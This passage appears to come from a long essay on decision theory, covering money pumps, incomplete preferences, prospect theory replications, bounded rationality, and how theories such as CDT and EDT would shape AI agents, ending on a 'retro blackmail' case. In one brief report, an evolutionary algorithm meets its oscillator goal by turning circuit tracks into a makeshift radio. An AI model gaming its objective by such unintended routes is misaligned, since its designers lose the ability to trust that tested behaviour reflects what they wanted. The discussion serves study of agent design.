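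The suggestion also resembles the redescription of Allais's lotteries. It preserves the rule of maximizing expected utility after updating by treating the disagreement as one about what the agent cares about. This again raises Broome's question of whether it is rational to care about money in a possibility that one knows did not happen. Similarly, the encyclopedia says that if agents carry out an earlier plan against their present wishes, and honoring the plan matters to them, this should be part of how they value the outcomes. One can always do this, but then the utility function has to contain the answer that people wanted a decision theory to provide.

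### Money pumps and incomplete preferences

Some writers hope to remove all this freedom by showing that an agent who departs from expected utility will end up worse off. The simplest case concerns transitivity. Suppose someone prefers a pear to an apple, a plum to a pear, and an apple to a plum, and will pay a cent for each improvement. She starts with an apple, trades it for a pear, the pear for a plum, and the plum for an apple. She ends up with an apple again, three cents poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump.

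People in AI safety call arguments of this kind coherence arguments. AI Impacts summarizes their conclusion as follows: whatever you care about, you do best by giving it consistent numerical values and maximizing their expected sum. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, still presents von Neumann and Morgenstern's result as a "coherence theorem" and supports it with a money pump. It adds that competition may favor agents that behave as if they were maximizing something, and warns that the classical picture assumes unlimited computing power.

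The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked this tradition in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). A coherence theorem, as he uses the term, would prove that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. He examined the theorems people cite and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses or exploitation. Dutch book arguments show that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from anyone whose credences break the laws of probability, but they place no conditions on preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

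Money-pump arguments come closer to what the tradition needs. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson constructed one for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Thornley replies that these arguments, unlike theorems, have debatable premises, and that the ones for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. Those three arguments therefore depend on whether an agent's preferences have to be complete.

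Thornley illustrates incomplete preferences with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may have no preference between the two. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg, just as it would break a tie between two identical piles of cash. But she may still have no preference after the dollar is added. In that case she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no single utility function can represent her preferences.

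A trader might try to exploit the gap in her preferences. She owns the egg and doesn't prefer it to the album, so she may swap it for the album. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, so she may swap again and lose a dollar for nothing. But her preferences never require her to make these swaps. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Under this policy, she won't accept the egg minus a dollar after giving up the egg. He shows that the policy never requires her to act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming and she can work out what she would do later.

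One critic answered that a trader could swap the two goods in whichever direction suited him, since someone with no preference between them would have no reason to object. But the policy gives her a reason to object to the second swap.

Chance creates a more serious problem, as another critic pointed out. Suppose a coin toss determines what she can choose from:

| | First option | Second option |
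|---|---|---|
| Heads | The egg minus $1 | The album |
| Tails | The egg | The album minus $1 |

She has no preference between the options in either row, so she might plan to take the egg minus a dollar on heads and the album minus a dollar on tails. That gives her an even chance of the egg or the album, minus a dollar either way. Planning to take the album on heads and the egg on tails would give her the same even chance without losing the dollar. Thornley's policy doesn't prevent the worse plan, because she never returns to an option she has turned down. The critic concluded that in a world full of chance events, an agent must complete its preferences in advance or risk losses like this one.

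She can avoid this loss without ranking the egg against the album, by comparing whole plans before the toss and rejecting any plan that is clearly worse than another. This answers the critic when she can foresee the possible choices. It requires more than Thornley's original policy, since she has to consider branches that may never happen, much as an updateless agent does.

Recent work represents incomplete preferences instead of trying to correct them. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, and proves that without it a family of utility functions can represent an agent's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that a common way of collecting human preference data to train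 AI systems makes people choose between alternatives even when they find them incomparable. These forced choices can make a fully rational person look irrational.

A family of utility functions doesn't determine a choice by itself. Suppose the egg has a utility of 100 on every function in the family, while the album's utility ranges from 80 to 120. If a rule forbids an option only when another is at least as good on every function and better on some, she may take either. A cautious rule that compares the options' lowest utilities recommends the egg. A rule that gives a weight of 0.4 to the lowest utility and 0.6 to the highest values the album at 104 and recommends it. Someone with incomplete preferences therefore needs a decision rule as well as her utilities, and theorists have proposed many.

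### How these choices constrain one another

Some combinations of rules for risk, updating and planning are self-defeating. Suppose an agent follows Buchak's rule with *r*(*p*) = *p*² and must choose between Lottery 1 and Lottery 2. Before it chooses, someone who has drawn the ticket offers to tell it whether the number is above 34. If the number is above 34, the agent gets $2,400 whichever lottery it chooses. If not, it can have $2,400 for certain, worth 10, or a 33/34 chance of $2,500, worth (33/34)² × 11, or about 10.36. So if it learns that the number is 34 or below, it gambles.

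At the beginning, the agent values gambling in that case at 9.91, because it amounts to choosing Lottery 1. If the agent never hears about the ticket, it chooses Lottery 2, which it values at 10. An agent that foresees this would give up as much as 0.09 to avoid free, relevant information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under ordinary conditions, an expected utility maximizer never has a reason to do so. Buchak defends the agent's choice by distinguishing what is rational for an agent that wants to form accurate beliefs from what is rational for one that wants to achieve its goals.

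The agent could instead plan in advance to take the sure $2,400 and keep to the plan, like McClennen's resolute chooser. It can then accept the information without harm, but if the number is 34 or below, it has to refuse a gamble it now prefers. The economist Peter Hammond would rule this out, because he requires an agent to treat a remaining choice the same way whether it arises alone or as part of a longer series. He proved that agents who meet this requirement and a continuity condition must rank their options by expected utility.

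A forum writer who recently mapped the possible combinations concludes from results like these that we can't tell whether a way of scoring gambles is coherent without also knowing what the agent supposes when it considers an act and how its later choices relate to its earlier plans. Each proof that an agent is penalized for one departure from the standard theory assumes other parts of that theory, so a second departure can protect the agent from the penalty. An agent that follows Buchak's rule, for example, can be exploited if it reconsiders at every step. If it commits to a complete plan instead, it is safe from certain loss, at least when it can foresee all the choices it will face.

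Hammond's result does not settle counterfactual mugging, though. For an expected utility maximizer, the best plan and the best later choices usually agree, because the value of a plan is the average of its values after each possible piece of news. This holds only if what the agent would do after one piece of news doesn't affect what happens after another. In counterfactual mugging, the payment on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails, so the best plan and the best later choice can conflict even for an agent with no special attitude to risk.

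Attitudes to risk still matter there. If the prize on heads is $250 instead of $10,000, the paying policy is worth $75 by expected utility. By Buchak's rule with *r*(*p*) = *p*², it is worth −$100 + (0.25 × $350) = −$12.50.

| | Decides after learning the result | Chooses a policy before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Refuses | Pays |
| Buchak's rule | Refuses | Refuses |

All four agents value each dollar equally, so their utilities alone don't determine which of them will pay.

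## Whether an ideal theory describes or guides people

People use decision theory for three purposes. A traveller can use it to work out whether to take the bus. Her friend can use it afterwards to judge whether she chose well. A transport planner can use it to predict how many people will take the bus, or to explain why they did. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2009 that no single version of the theory can serve even two of these purposes. If he is right, we learn little from calling a decision theory ideal unless we know which purpose it is meant to serve.

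### One theory for three jobs

All versions of the theory share a core of credences, utilities and axioms. In a review of Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Buchak (2009) explains that anyone who uses this core must also say what utility measures, when two outcomes count as the same, and how choices at different times should fit together. Bermúdez argues that no set of answers suits more than one purpose.

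Suppose utility measures preference, and an agent prefers whatever she chooses. The theory then gives her some guidance, since it requires her choices to be consistent. But a critic cannot use it to fault a choice of a kind the agent has never made before, because whatever she chooses will count as what she prefers. Nor does the theory explain her choices, since saying that she took the bus because she preferred it would mean only that she took the bus.

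We could count only the preferences on which an agent's words and choices agree. But when they disagree, she has to decide which to endorse, and for that she needs a considered preference about which to endorse, and so on without end. Or we could say that utility measures how good the outcomes really are. A critic can then assess any choice, but the agent can't reason from facts about goodness that she doesn't know. She can reason only from her beliefs about what is good, and those beliefs explain her behavior whether or not they are right.

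The question of when two outcomes are the same causes a different conflict. In a well-known experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people imagined a disease that threatened 600 lives. Some options were described by how many people would be saved, and others by how many would die:

| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Described as lives saved | 200 people are saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is |
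| Described as lives lost | 400 lives are lost | 1/3 chance that no lives are lost, 2/3 chance that 600 are |

The two rows describe the same options, but people tend to prefer the sure option in the first row and the gamble in the second. A theory that requires equivalent descriptions to receive the same utility gives a critic clear grounds for objecting to these preferences, but a psychologist who used it to predict people's answers would get many of them wrong.

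The philosopher Frederic Schick lets utilities depend on how the agent understands an outcome. A surgeon operating on a murderer may value "the patient lives" more highly than "the murderer lives". This helps explain what the surgeon does, but Schick's theory provides no way to assess the surgeon's understanding. Broome's rule for telling outcomes apart is little help to a critic either, because she must already know which preferences are rational to apply it.

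Bermúdez's last conflict concerns time. Suppose someone doesn't want to drink tonight, but knows that she will want to if she goes to a bar. She would most like to go and not drink. A sophisticated chooser takes her future choices into account and stays at home, while a resolute chooser goes to the bar and doesn't drink, as she planned. Bermúdez thinks that resolute choice suits people who assess or explain her behavior, because they see her as one agent over time. But it doesn't help her once she is at the bar. She has no motive to keep her resolution unless she still wants to, and in that case she is just acting on her present preferences.

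Bermúdez then argues that no version of the theory can do any of the three jobs, because the jobs depend on each other. We ought to make our beliefs and desires obey the axioms only because we deliberate with them, he says, so a theory that can't guide deliberation can't be a legitimate standard for assessing it. Buchak finds his case against combining the jobs mostly convincing, but she rejects this last step. A critic can fault someone for overlooking an option, even though that person couldn't have deliberated about it. So a theory can be used to assess choices even if it can't guide them. Someone who wants to keep assessment and guidance together could assess only what the agent does with the information she has, and treat overlooking an option as a different kind of failing.

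Buchak's reply fits Garfinkel's distinction between a standard of right choice and a decision procedure. A philosopher who thinks CDT is the correct standard doesn't need it to predict anyone's behavior, or even to be useful at the moment of choice. Bermúdez's argument is a bigger problem for those who hope a theory of ideal choice will also describe what people do.

### How people choose under risk

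Kahneman and Tversky proposed the best-known descriptive alternative, prospect theory, in 1979. In this theory, people evaluate gains and losses from a reference point, often what they have now, rather than their total wealth. A loss counts for more than a gain of the same size, an effect called loss aversion. People also replace probabilities with decision weights. *Kahneman's Insights for Climate Risks* explains that these weights are generally too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones.

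Suppose a woman wins $100 in a raffle, and the organizer offers to swap it for a coin toss that pays $250 on heads and nothing on tails. Let losses count twice as much as gains. This was the median in *QALYs without bias?*, a study of methods for valuing health. For simplicity, treat an even chance as having a weight of 0.5, and let each extra dollar matter as much as the last. If she already thinks of the $100 as hers, the toss will either win her $150 or lose her $100:

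Toss the coin: (0.5 × 150) − (0.5 × 2 × 100) = −25

Keep the $100: 0

If she still thinks of herself as having won nothing, there are only gains to consider:

Toss the coin: 0.5 × 250 = 125

Keep the $100: 100

She keeps the money in the first case and tosses the coin in the second, although the options would leave her with the same amounts in both cases. An expected utility maximizer who cares about total wealth would make the same choice each time.

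Decision weights matter more when the probabilities are small. If the health study's median estimate for losses also applies to money, a 1% chance has a weight of about 2.1%. Someone facing a 1% chance of losing $5,000 would then pay up to about $103 for insurance, even though the average loss is $50. Loss aversion makes no difference here, because the premium is also a loss.

In Kahneman and Tversky's original experiments, between 64 and 141 people answered each question. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the 20 original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They translated the questions into local languages, updated the sums of money and asked everyone all 17. They counted a result as replicated if people favored the same option as in 1979 by a statistically significant margin.

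With all the countries combined, participants showed the same preference as in 1979 on 15 of the 16 questions that had produced a clear one. Ruggeri and colleagues also compared pairs of questions, including pairs like Allais's, that Kahneman and Tversky had used to reveal departures from expected utility theory, and 12 of the 13 comparisons replicated. Most effects were weaker than in 1979. When each question was examined in each country, 81% of the results replicated, and 77% of the effects were smaller than the originals.

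The failed comparison tested the reflection effect, the tendency to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to seek it when choosing between losses. People divided almost evenly on both questions, so they had no preference to reverse. Another replication, *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, found that 84% of people avoided risk for gains and 56% did so for losses. The difference was in the expected direction, but most people still avoided risk when choosing between losses.

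Ruggeri and colleagues report that prospect theory can account for 91% of the choices and expected utility theory for about 44%. Some of this gap arises because prospect theory permits more combinations of answers. In a pair of choices like Allais's, two of the four possible combinations are consistent with expected utility theory, and prospect theory also allows a third. People who answered at random would therefore fit expected utility theory half the time and prospect theory three-quarters of the time. Even against these baselines, prospect theory does well and expected utility theory does badly.

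The replication did not test loss aversion directly, and other experiments suggest it is less stable than the calculation above assumes. Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, varied the range of gains and losses that people saw. Depending on the range, people gave losses more weight than gains, equal weight, or less weight. So the 2 in the calculation may partly reflect the amounts someone has recently seen, and not only a fixed feature of her preferences.

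A theory that describes a group's choices well can still describe its individual members badly. Nilsson and Juslin, in *Replications will not help*, accept that the patterns prospect theory predicts replicate, but deny that this shows how any individual thinks. They say that a typical person shows little more than half the departures from expected utility theory that prospect theory predicts. They also suspect that questions about lotteries largely measure how well people handle numbers. Ruggeri and colleagues agree that the patterns are not universal and warn policymakers not to forget the people who choose differently.

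Expected utility theory therefore describes people's choices poorly, but it could still be a good standard for them. The experiments don't show which departures from it are mistakes. Hardly anyone would defend the woman who changes her mind about the coin toss because of how she thinks of her $100, but Buchak defends the people who make Allais's choices. Both patterns turn up reliably in experiments, so we need a normative argument to judge whether each is a mistake.

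### Disagreement over Newcomb's problem

People disagree about which answer to Newcomb's problem is the mistake. In an experiment that MacAskill and colleagues report, the stakes affected people's answers, which suggests that people don't simply follow CDT or EDT.

Such results cannot show which theory is right. If most decision theorists take both boxes, that may be because they have thought carefully about the problem, or because people who find two-boxing obvious are more likely to become decision theorists. If people outside philosophy lean towards one box, they may have good judgment, or they may have overlooked that the predictor has already filled the boxes. Someone who answers "one box" might also mean that it is the rational act, or only that it pays to be the kind of person who takes one box.

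The disagreement weakens arguments that rely on how obvious an answer feels. If only one answer is right and a group divides evenly, half its members have the wrong intuition, however strongly they feel it. We would need an independent reason to trust one half more than the other.

### Standards that people cannot meet

Nobody obeys all the axioms of expected utility theory all the time, or works out every consequence of what she believes. In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr (2022) argues that there is still a point in describing an agent who does. Her subject is mainly belief, but she thinks some of her points also apply to choice.

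In Carr's example, Kerry's library books are due at 6:00, but it is 5:40 and she is an hour from the library. She ought to return the books by 6:00. But given where she is, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true because they apply the same rules while holding different circumstances fixed. Carr thinks rationality works the same way. Ideal rationality is what the rules require when we hold none of our mental limits fixed, and everyday rationality is what they require when we hold some of them fixed. On this view, the ideal applies to human beings, and we can measure ourselves against it even though we always fall short.

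Using an ideal theory as a standard to measure people against doesn't show them how to improve, because the second-best option may be very different from the best one. Suppose that for the woman who doesn't want to drink, going to the bar and staying sober is worth 10, staying at home is worth 6, and going and drinking is worth 0. An ideal agent goes and stays sober. If *p* is the chance that the woman will drink if she goes, going is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is less than 6 when *p* is above 40%. Someone with self-control that weak will therefore do worse on average by going to the bar, as the ideal agent does, than by staying at home.

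Carr argues that only the ideal standard avoids arbitrary choices, because any less demanding standard requires us to decide which limits to excuse. We excuse people for calculating slowly but criticize them for overrating their own driving, even though both failings are common and people can reduce both with effort. Carr concludes that convention or context determines which limits we excuse.

Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, suggests a less arbitrary line. He would excuse the limits that belong to a person's cognitive architecture, the features of her mind that stay constant over time and across tasks, such as the capacity of her working memory. Her architecture does not force her to overrate her driving, since she could have reasoned better with the same mind. Thorstad admits that the line isn't perfectly sharp but points out that cognitive scientists already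 use it for other purposes.

He also distinguishes two things people call ideals. One describes the most perfect state that beings like us could reach, and someone who starts there must then ask how much of that perfection we can fairly demand from anyone. The other is a normative standard for directly judging what a particular person does, given her abilities and surroundings, such as "Use the most reliable method available to you." In chess, a flawless game is an ideal state, whereas "play the best move you can find before your time runs out" is a standard, and a beginner can meet it on every move and still lose.

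Thorstad thinks that a theory of rationality for limited agents should consist of standards. On this view, people can often be rational when they use heuristics, simple methods that ignore some of the evidence or skip some of the reasoning. Heuristics save effort, and they may be the only methods a person can carry out. They can also be more accurate. A shopkeeper with five weeks of sales figures may forecast better from their average than from a complicated curve through all five points, because the curve also fits the chance variation in those weeks. But each heuristic works well in some environments and badly in others, so Thorstad thinks it makes little sense to call one rational without saying where someone is using it.

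The philosopher Paul Weirich stays closer to expected utility theory. In a review of Weirich's book *Realistic Decision Theory*, Morton (2005) identifies two central rules. People who can easily correct their mistakes should do so and then maximize expected utility. People who also have limited mental powers should make a reasonable effort to correct their mistakes and then maximize it. Some mistakes can't be corrected. For example, someone may start taking trains because of an irrational fear of flying and then discover that trains are comfortable, which gives her a good reason for a preference that began as a mistake.

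Weirich also separates a choice from the process that led to it. Suppose an investor has plenty of evidence that the stock market is about to crash, but sells her shares because of a horoscope. She has made the right choice by a bad process, so a full evaluation has to consider both.

Morton doubts that rules like Weirich's can guide many people. Maximizing utility takes effort, so a person who included that effort in her calculations might conclude early in life that she should never try to maximize again. She might also be unable to tell which of her mistakes she can correct with reasonable effort. Morton suspects that Weirich would call such a person incurably irrational, and remarks that she "looks a lot like you and me". She might also take the first step of an excellent plan and then fail disastrously to take the second, as in the bar example.

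Morton suggests that there may be no such rules. Few philosophers think there are rules telling us what to believe, but we still have useful principles for weighing evidence and deciding which hypotheses to take seriously. Decision theory might give us similar help. The lack of rules would disappoint anyone who wants instructions, but it would not affect the theory's use as a standard for judging choices.

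### Testing whether heuristics are optimal

Whether a heuristic makes the best use of a person's limited abilities is partly an empirical question. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths study this question with a method they call resource-rational analysis, which applies the idea of bounded optimality to people. A researcher describes the problem a person is trying to solve, the mental steps available, and the time and effort each step takes. The researcher then works out the best method under those limits and compares it with what people do.

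For example, suppose someone will win $1 if she guesses correctly which of two restaurants a friend would prefer. She can recall the friend's past choices. Each memory points to the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the others, and she would pay 5 cents to avoid the effort of recalling one. She guesses the restaurant that most of the memories she recalls point to.

| Memories recalled | Chance of being right | Value with a $1 prize | Value with a $10 prize |
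|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | $0.65 | $6.95 |
| 3 | 78.4% | $0.63 | $7.69 |
| 5 | 83.7% | $0.59 | $8.12 |

With $1 at stake, the best of these methods is to rely on a single memory, even though it will mislead her 30% of the time. Judged only by her errors, she would seem careless. With $10 at stake, she should recall at least five memories. Researchers can therefore test whether she is using her abilities well by changing the prize. If she still relies on one memory when the prize is $10, she is probably following a habit regardless of the stakes.

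The comparison means little unless researchers can measure the costs separately. If they can choose the costs freely after seeing the results, they can make almost any behavior look optimal, much as we can describe any behavior as maximizing some utility function. They have to estimate the costs from other tasks, or use the analysis to predict how people will behave when the stakes change.

Andrew Howes and colleagues used similar reasoning to defend a habit that looks plainly irrational. Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, illustrates it with a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. The diner switches to the Xi'an noodles when she notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles. A dish she would never order has changed her choice between the other two. Experimenters have often observed people making this kind of switch.

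Howes and colleagues assume that the diner has stable preferences but can only estimate them imperfectly, so the extra dish gives her information. Suppose that, as far as she can tell, her enjoyment of any dish could be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. She expects 50 from the Xi'an noodles and, after some thought, 55 from the eggplant. If she then sees that the noodles are better than the extra dish, her estimate for them should rise to about 67, the average for the better of two such dishes, and she should switch to the noodles. Howes and colleagues argue that people in an earlier experiment were likewise trying to get the most value from uncertain estimates.

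Aronowitz warns against treating a successful model like this as a picture of how the mind works. She describes another model with the same mathematics, based on the philosopher Thomas Icard's work. In that model, the diner's preferences are her dispositions to arrive at one estimate or another, and there is no stable ranking hidden in her mind. Icard compares such a process to a Galton box, in which balls fall through rows of pegs and pile up in the shape of a bell curve, although nothing in the box stores the curve.

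| | Stable preferences, imperfectly known | Preferences as dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| Does she have a consistent ranking of the dishes? | Yes | No |
| Do her choices always reflect her preferences? | No | Yes |

The two models predict the same choices, so we can't tell which is right by watching the diner order. Decision theory doesn't help either, in Aronowitz's view, because it specifies only what an ideal agent would choose, not how the agent works internally. Brain scans won't help until someone explains what it takes for a brain to represent a preference. Aronowitz hopes the matter can be settled, but she doesn't think we have a way to do so yet. We could therefore show that people choose like an ideal agent with limited information without showing that they contain anything like an ideal agent.

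### Scaling a person up

This uncertainty about what people's preferences are matters when we ask what a person would choose if she were much more intelligent. Ngo describes an argument with a friend about whether someone may accept contradictions among his moral preferences. The friend compared this to having an intuition that 51 is prime and adopting it as an axiom. He thought the contradiction would break Ngo's thinking if Ngo had a vastly larger brain. Ngo replied that a much smarter agent might still consist of loosely connected parts, as humans do, and that there may be "no canonical way" to scale him up.

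The diner shows what he might mean. We could let her think about the menu for a thousand hours, until her average estimates settled, but she might rank the dishes differently if she did this while hungry than if she did it after a meal. We could strengthen her deliberate reasoning and let it overrule her gut reactions, or refine her gut reactions and use her reasoning to serve them. Each change would make her more capable, but nothing about her as she is now clearly makes one of the resulting versions the right one.

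The strongest reply is that an ideal theory needs only the features that all good ways of scaling her up have in common. Any version of her that can do arithmetic will find out that 51 is 3 times 17, and any version that can subtract will notice that saving 200 people out of 600 means losing 400. She will then see that her two answers to the disease problem conflict, and will presumably revise one of them. If so, the requirement to treat equivalent descriptions alike doesn't depend on how we scale her up.

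Her revised answer might still depend on the framing. She will choose the sure option if she trusts her reaction to the lives saved, but gamble if she trusts her reaction to the lives lost. Each option saves 200 people on average, and expected utility theory permits either choice, depending on how she values additional lives. The reply therefore supports an ideal of consistency but doesn't give her a unique set of ideal preferences.

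Ngo could also question whether every smarter version of her would become consistent. People who know that two lines are the same length can still see one as longer, and a mind made of loosely connected parts might keep reacting differently to "saved" and "lost" long after working out that the two descriptions are equivalent. Someone who believes in an ideal theory can say that such a mind would still be making a mistake, but that is a judgment about how it ought to choose, and it gives us no reason to expect greater intelligence to remove the mistake.

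## Whether an ideal theory tells us how to build AI or what AI will do

Nothing about a person as she is now determines which more capable version of her would be the right one. Engineers who build an AI system have to answer that question for the system, because they decide how it will make choices, or at least how it will learn to make them. An ideal decision theory might therefore be more useful to them than to a woman wondering whether to go to a bar.

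Suppose a company plans to send a machine to face Newcomb's predictor. A philosopher may ask which choice is rational once the machine is in front of the boxes. The company's engineers want to know which machine it is rational to build. An investor who hears that they trained the machine by trial and error may want to know how many boxes it will take. A causal theorist can answer, without contradiction, that taking both boxes is rational, that the company should build a machine that takes one, and that the machine's behavior will depend on its training.

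### Defining the best action

Soares and Fallenstein want an exact specification of the best action available to an agent, even though no machine could run it. Their reason is that tests cannot show that a powerful system will decide well in situations nobody thought to test. Their example is a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by varying them and keeping the best. In 2002, researchers used one to evolve a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The algorithm would have evolved an oscillator on a simulated circuit board, but on a real board it turned the circuit tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers.

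A reader of the paper objected that, in general, nobody can know what a program will do without running it. The reply was that the project has two stages. The first is to define "the best action", assuming all the information one could want, including facts no computer could work out. The second is to find out how a machine inside the world, with finite computing power, could come close to that.

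Even the first stage is hard if the agent is deterministic. EDT evaluates an act by the probability of each outcome given the act, which is a ratio:

*P*(*O* given *A*) = *P*(*O* and *A*) / *P*(*A*)

Suppose the company's machine is deterministic and will take both boxes. A complete description of the machine implies that it will not take one box, so the probability of its taking one box is 0. The formula then divides zero by zero when applied to taking one box. We can use EDT to calculate what the machine will get by taking both boxes, but not to compare this with what it would get by taking one.

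One could leave the description slightly uncertain, so that every act has some small probability. Soares and Fallenstein find this unsatisfactory because the small probability may come from something irrelevant. For example, an agent's program might almost always make it choose the worse of two acts, so that it chooses the better one only if cosmic rays have damaged its hardware. Suppose the better act is worth 10, the worse one is worth 6, and the damage costs 7 to repair. Given that the agent chooses the better act, it almost certainly needs the repair, so EDT values that act at about 3 and recommends the worse one, even though choosing the better act doesn't cause the damage.

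They also describe a case in which this kind of reasoning costs an agent a lot of money. An AI system that trades stocks has invested in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal there, which would lose the system $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal will happen and predicts whether the system would pay her $100 million if she asked. She sends a message explaining all this and asking for the money in two cases: if there will be no scandal and she expects the system to pay, or if there will be a scandal and she expects it to refuse.

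Once the message arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an EDT agent pays $100 million to avoid the news that it has lost $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, so she writes to it whenever there is no scandal:

Pays when asked: (0.996 × $100 million) + (0.004 × $150 million) = $100.2 million lost on average

Refuses when asked: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million lost on average

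CDT avoids both difficulties. In computer scientist Judea Pearl's version, one draws a graph of what causes what, cuts the links between the agent's act and its causes, and sets the act to each possible value in turn. The scandal doesn't depend on the payment, so a CDT agent refuses. But a full description of a machine's transistors has no single point labelled "the act". Some acts may also require so much computation that the machine overheats, and a graph that leaves out the hardware won't show this. Soares and Fallenstein add that CDT fails when other systems share or predict the agent's reasoning, as in the game between twins.

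### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe a procedure that needs neither probabilities nor a causal graph. It looks for mathematical proofs about what would happen:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome, consider each act and search for a proof that if the agent's program returns this act, the outcome follows.
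3. Return the first act for which such a proof exists. If no act has one, move to the next outcome.

In their version of the twin game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The procedure first looks for a proof that one of the acts leads to 3. It finds none, because the twin always does the same thing. It then looks for a proof that one of the acts leads to 2, finds one for cooperating, and cooperates. The twin doesn't have to be specified separately, because the proof covers every place where the program runs.

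The procedure can give a badly wrong answer when someone uses it to evaluate a different program. Suppose a program can return High, Medium or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and always returns Low. One can prove that the program doesn't return Medium and, since anything follows from a falsehood, that if it returns Medium, the outcome is 3. If the procedure considers Medium before High, it will report that Medium is the best act.

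This doesn't happen when an agent runs the procedure on itself. If arithmetic proved that the agent would not perform some act, it would also prove that this act leads to the best outcome. The agent would then perform either that act, contradicting the proof, or another act that provably leads to the best outcome. So as long as arithmetic is consistent, false proofs of this kind can't lead the agent to accept a worse outcome than it could provably have had. But engineers would also want to evaluate machines that don't run the procedure, and the procedure is unreliable for evaluating those. It also fails when chance affects the outcome, because there may be no proof that any act leads to a good result.

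Agents that know too much about themselves face a similar danger. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that standard Bayesian reasoners are certain of every logical truth, so one that knows its own source code should also know what it will do. Demski explains the problem in the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), using a choice between $5 and $10. Someone who is sure she will take the $10 may believe something absurd about taking the $5, such as that she would do it only if she were blind. This is harmless because she takes the $10 anyway. But a formal reasoner could be sure that it will take the $5 and believe something absurd about taking the $10. That belief then keeps it from taking the $10, so it never learns that the belief is false.

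A commenter suggested giving every act a tiny chance of being chosen. Scott Garrabrant, Demski's co-author, replied that an agent that actually experiments will sometimes do something it can't undo, such as shutting itself off. Taking the $10 at random may also have different results from taking it on purpose. Another remedy is the "chicken rule", under which an agent does something else whenever it proves that it will perform a certain act. With enough time, an agent that follows the rule proves that taking $5 gets it $5 and taking $10 gets it $10. But the rule depends on the agent noticing everything its proofs imply. An agent that proved "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without separating the two halves could still fall into the trap.

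Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that there may be no satisfactory general method of reasoning about such suppositions. If there isn't one, practical methods have no complete definition of the best action to approximate. An engineer can still make progress on what to build, because someone programming a machine has real alternatives to choose from.

### Which agents the theories would build

In an online discussion in 2019, Garfinkel said that he was fairly sympathetic to CDT but didn't think anyone should build AI systems that always act as CDT recommends. He thought the few other CDT supporters he knew wouldn't build such systems either. If supporters of every theory would build one-boxing machines, designers have little need to follow the philosophical dispute. He concluded that engaging with the academic literature was probably not urgent for people in AI safety.

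Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that what makes a decision good is much the same question for an AI as for a brain, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. Garfinkel agreed, since his distinction between standards and procedures applies equally to brains and machines.

Bensinger also argued that the agent CDT would build is not the agent that supporters of FDT want. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difference with an agent that can rewrite its own program before it plays the twin game. If it does this before anyone copies it, the copy will have the new program too. Changing to a program that cooperates therefore causes both players to cooperate, and the agent gets 2 instead of 1, so CDT recommends the change.

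Now suppose the agent gets its chance only after the copying, and that the copy gets the same chance. Let *p* be the probability that the copy will cooperate. Under CDT, this probability is the same whatever the agent does:

Change to a cooperative program: 2*p*

Keep the old program: 2*p* + 1

CDT recommends keeping the old program. The copy reasons the same way, and each gets 1.

When a CDT agent changes its own program as CDT recommends, people in AI safety call the resulting agent "son of CDT". It takes account of copies and predictions of itself that others make after the change, but it treats earlier ones as fixed. Its preferences are the same in both cases, and only the timing differs. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that giving a machine the right preferences is not enough, because its behavior also depends on how it works out what would happen if it acted differently.

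Bensinger gave an example in which several people would all do better if they voted as a group. He argued that someone who adopts son of CDT at the age of 20 would cooperate with people whose thinking converged with hers the following summer, but not with people who think like her because they grew up together, and he saw no principled reason to treat the two differently. Garfinkel doubted that she would respond to either similarity, since changing herself would not cause the others to vote differently. Garfinkel seems right about this example. Talking with her friends over the summer makes her own choice better evidence of what they will do, but her vote still has no effect on theirs unless they predict it and respond. It does matter whether someone copies or examines an agent before or after it adopts son of CDT, as in a case of blackmail that Soares and Fallenstein describe.

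### Retro blackmail

A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost him and a wealthy AI system $150 million each unless the system pays $100 million. He is honest and risk-averse, and he can perfectly predict the system's response from its source code, so he releases the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay. Once he has released it, a CDT agent pays because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million.

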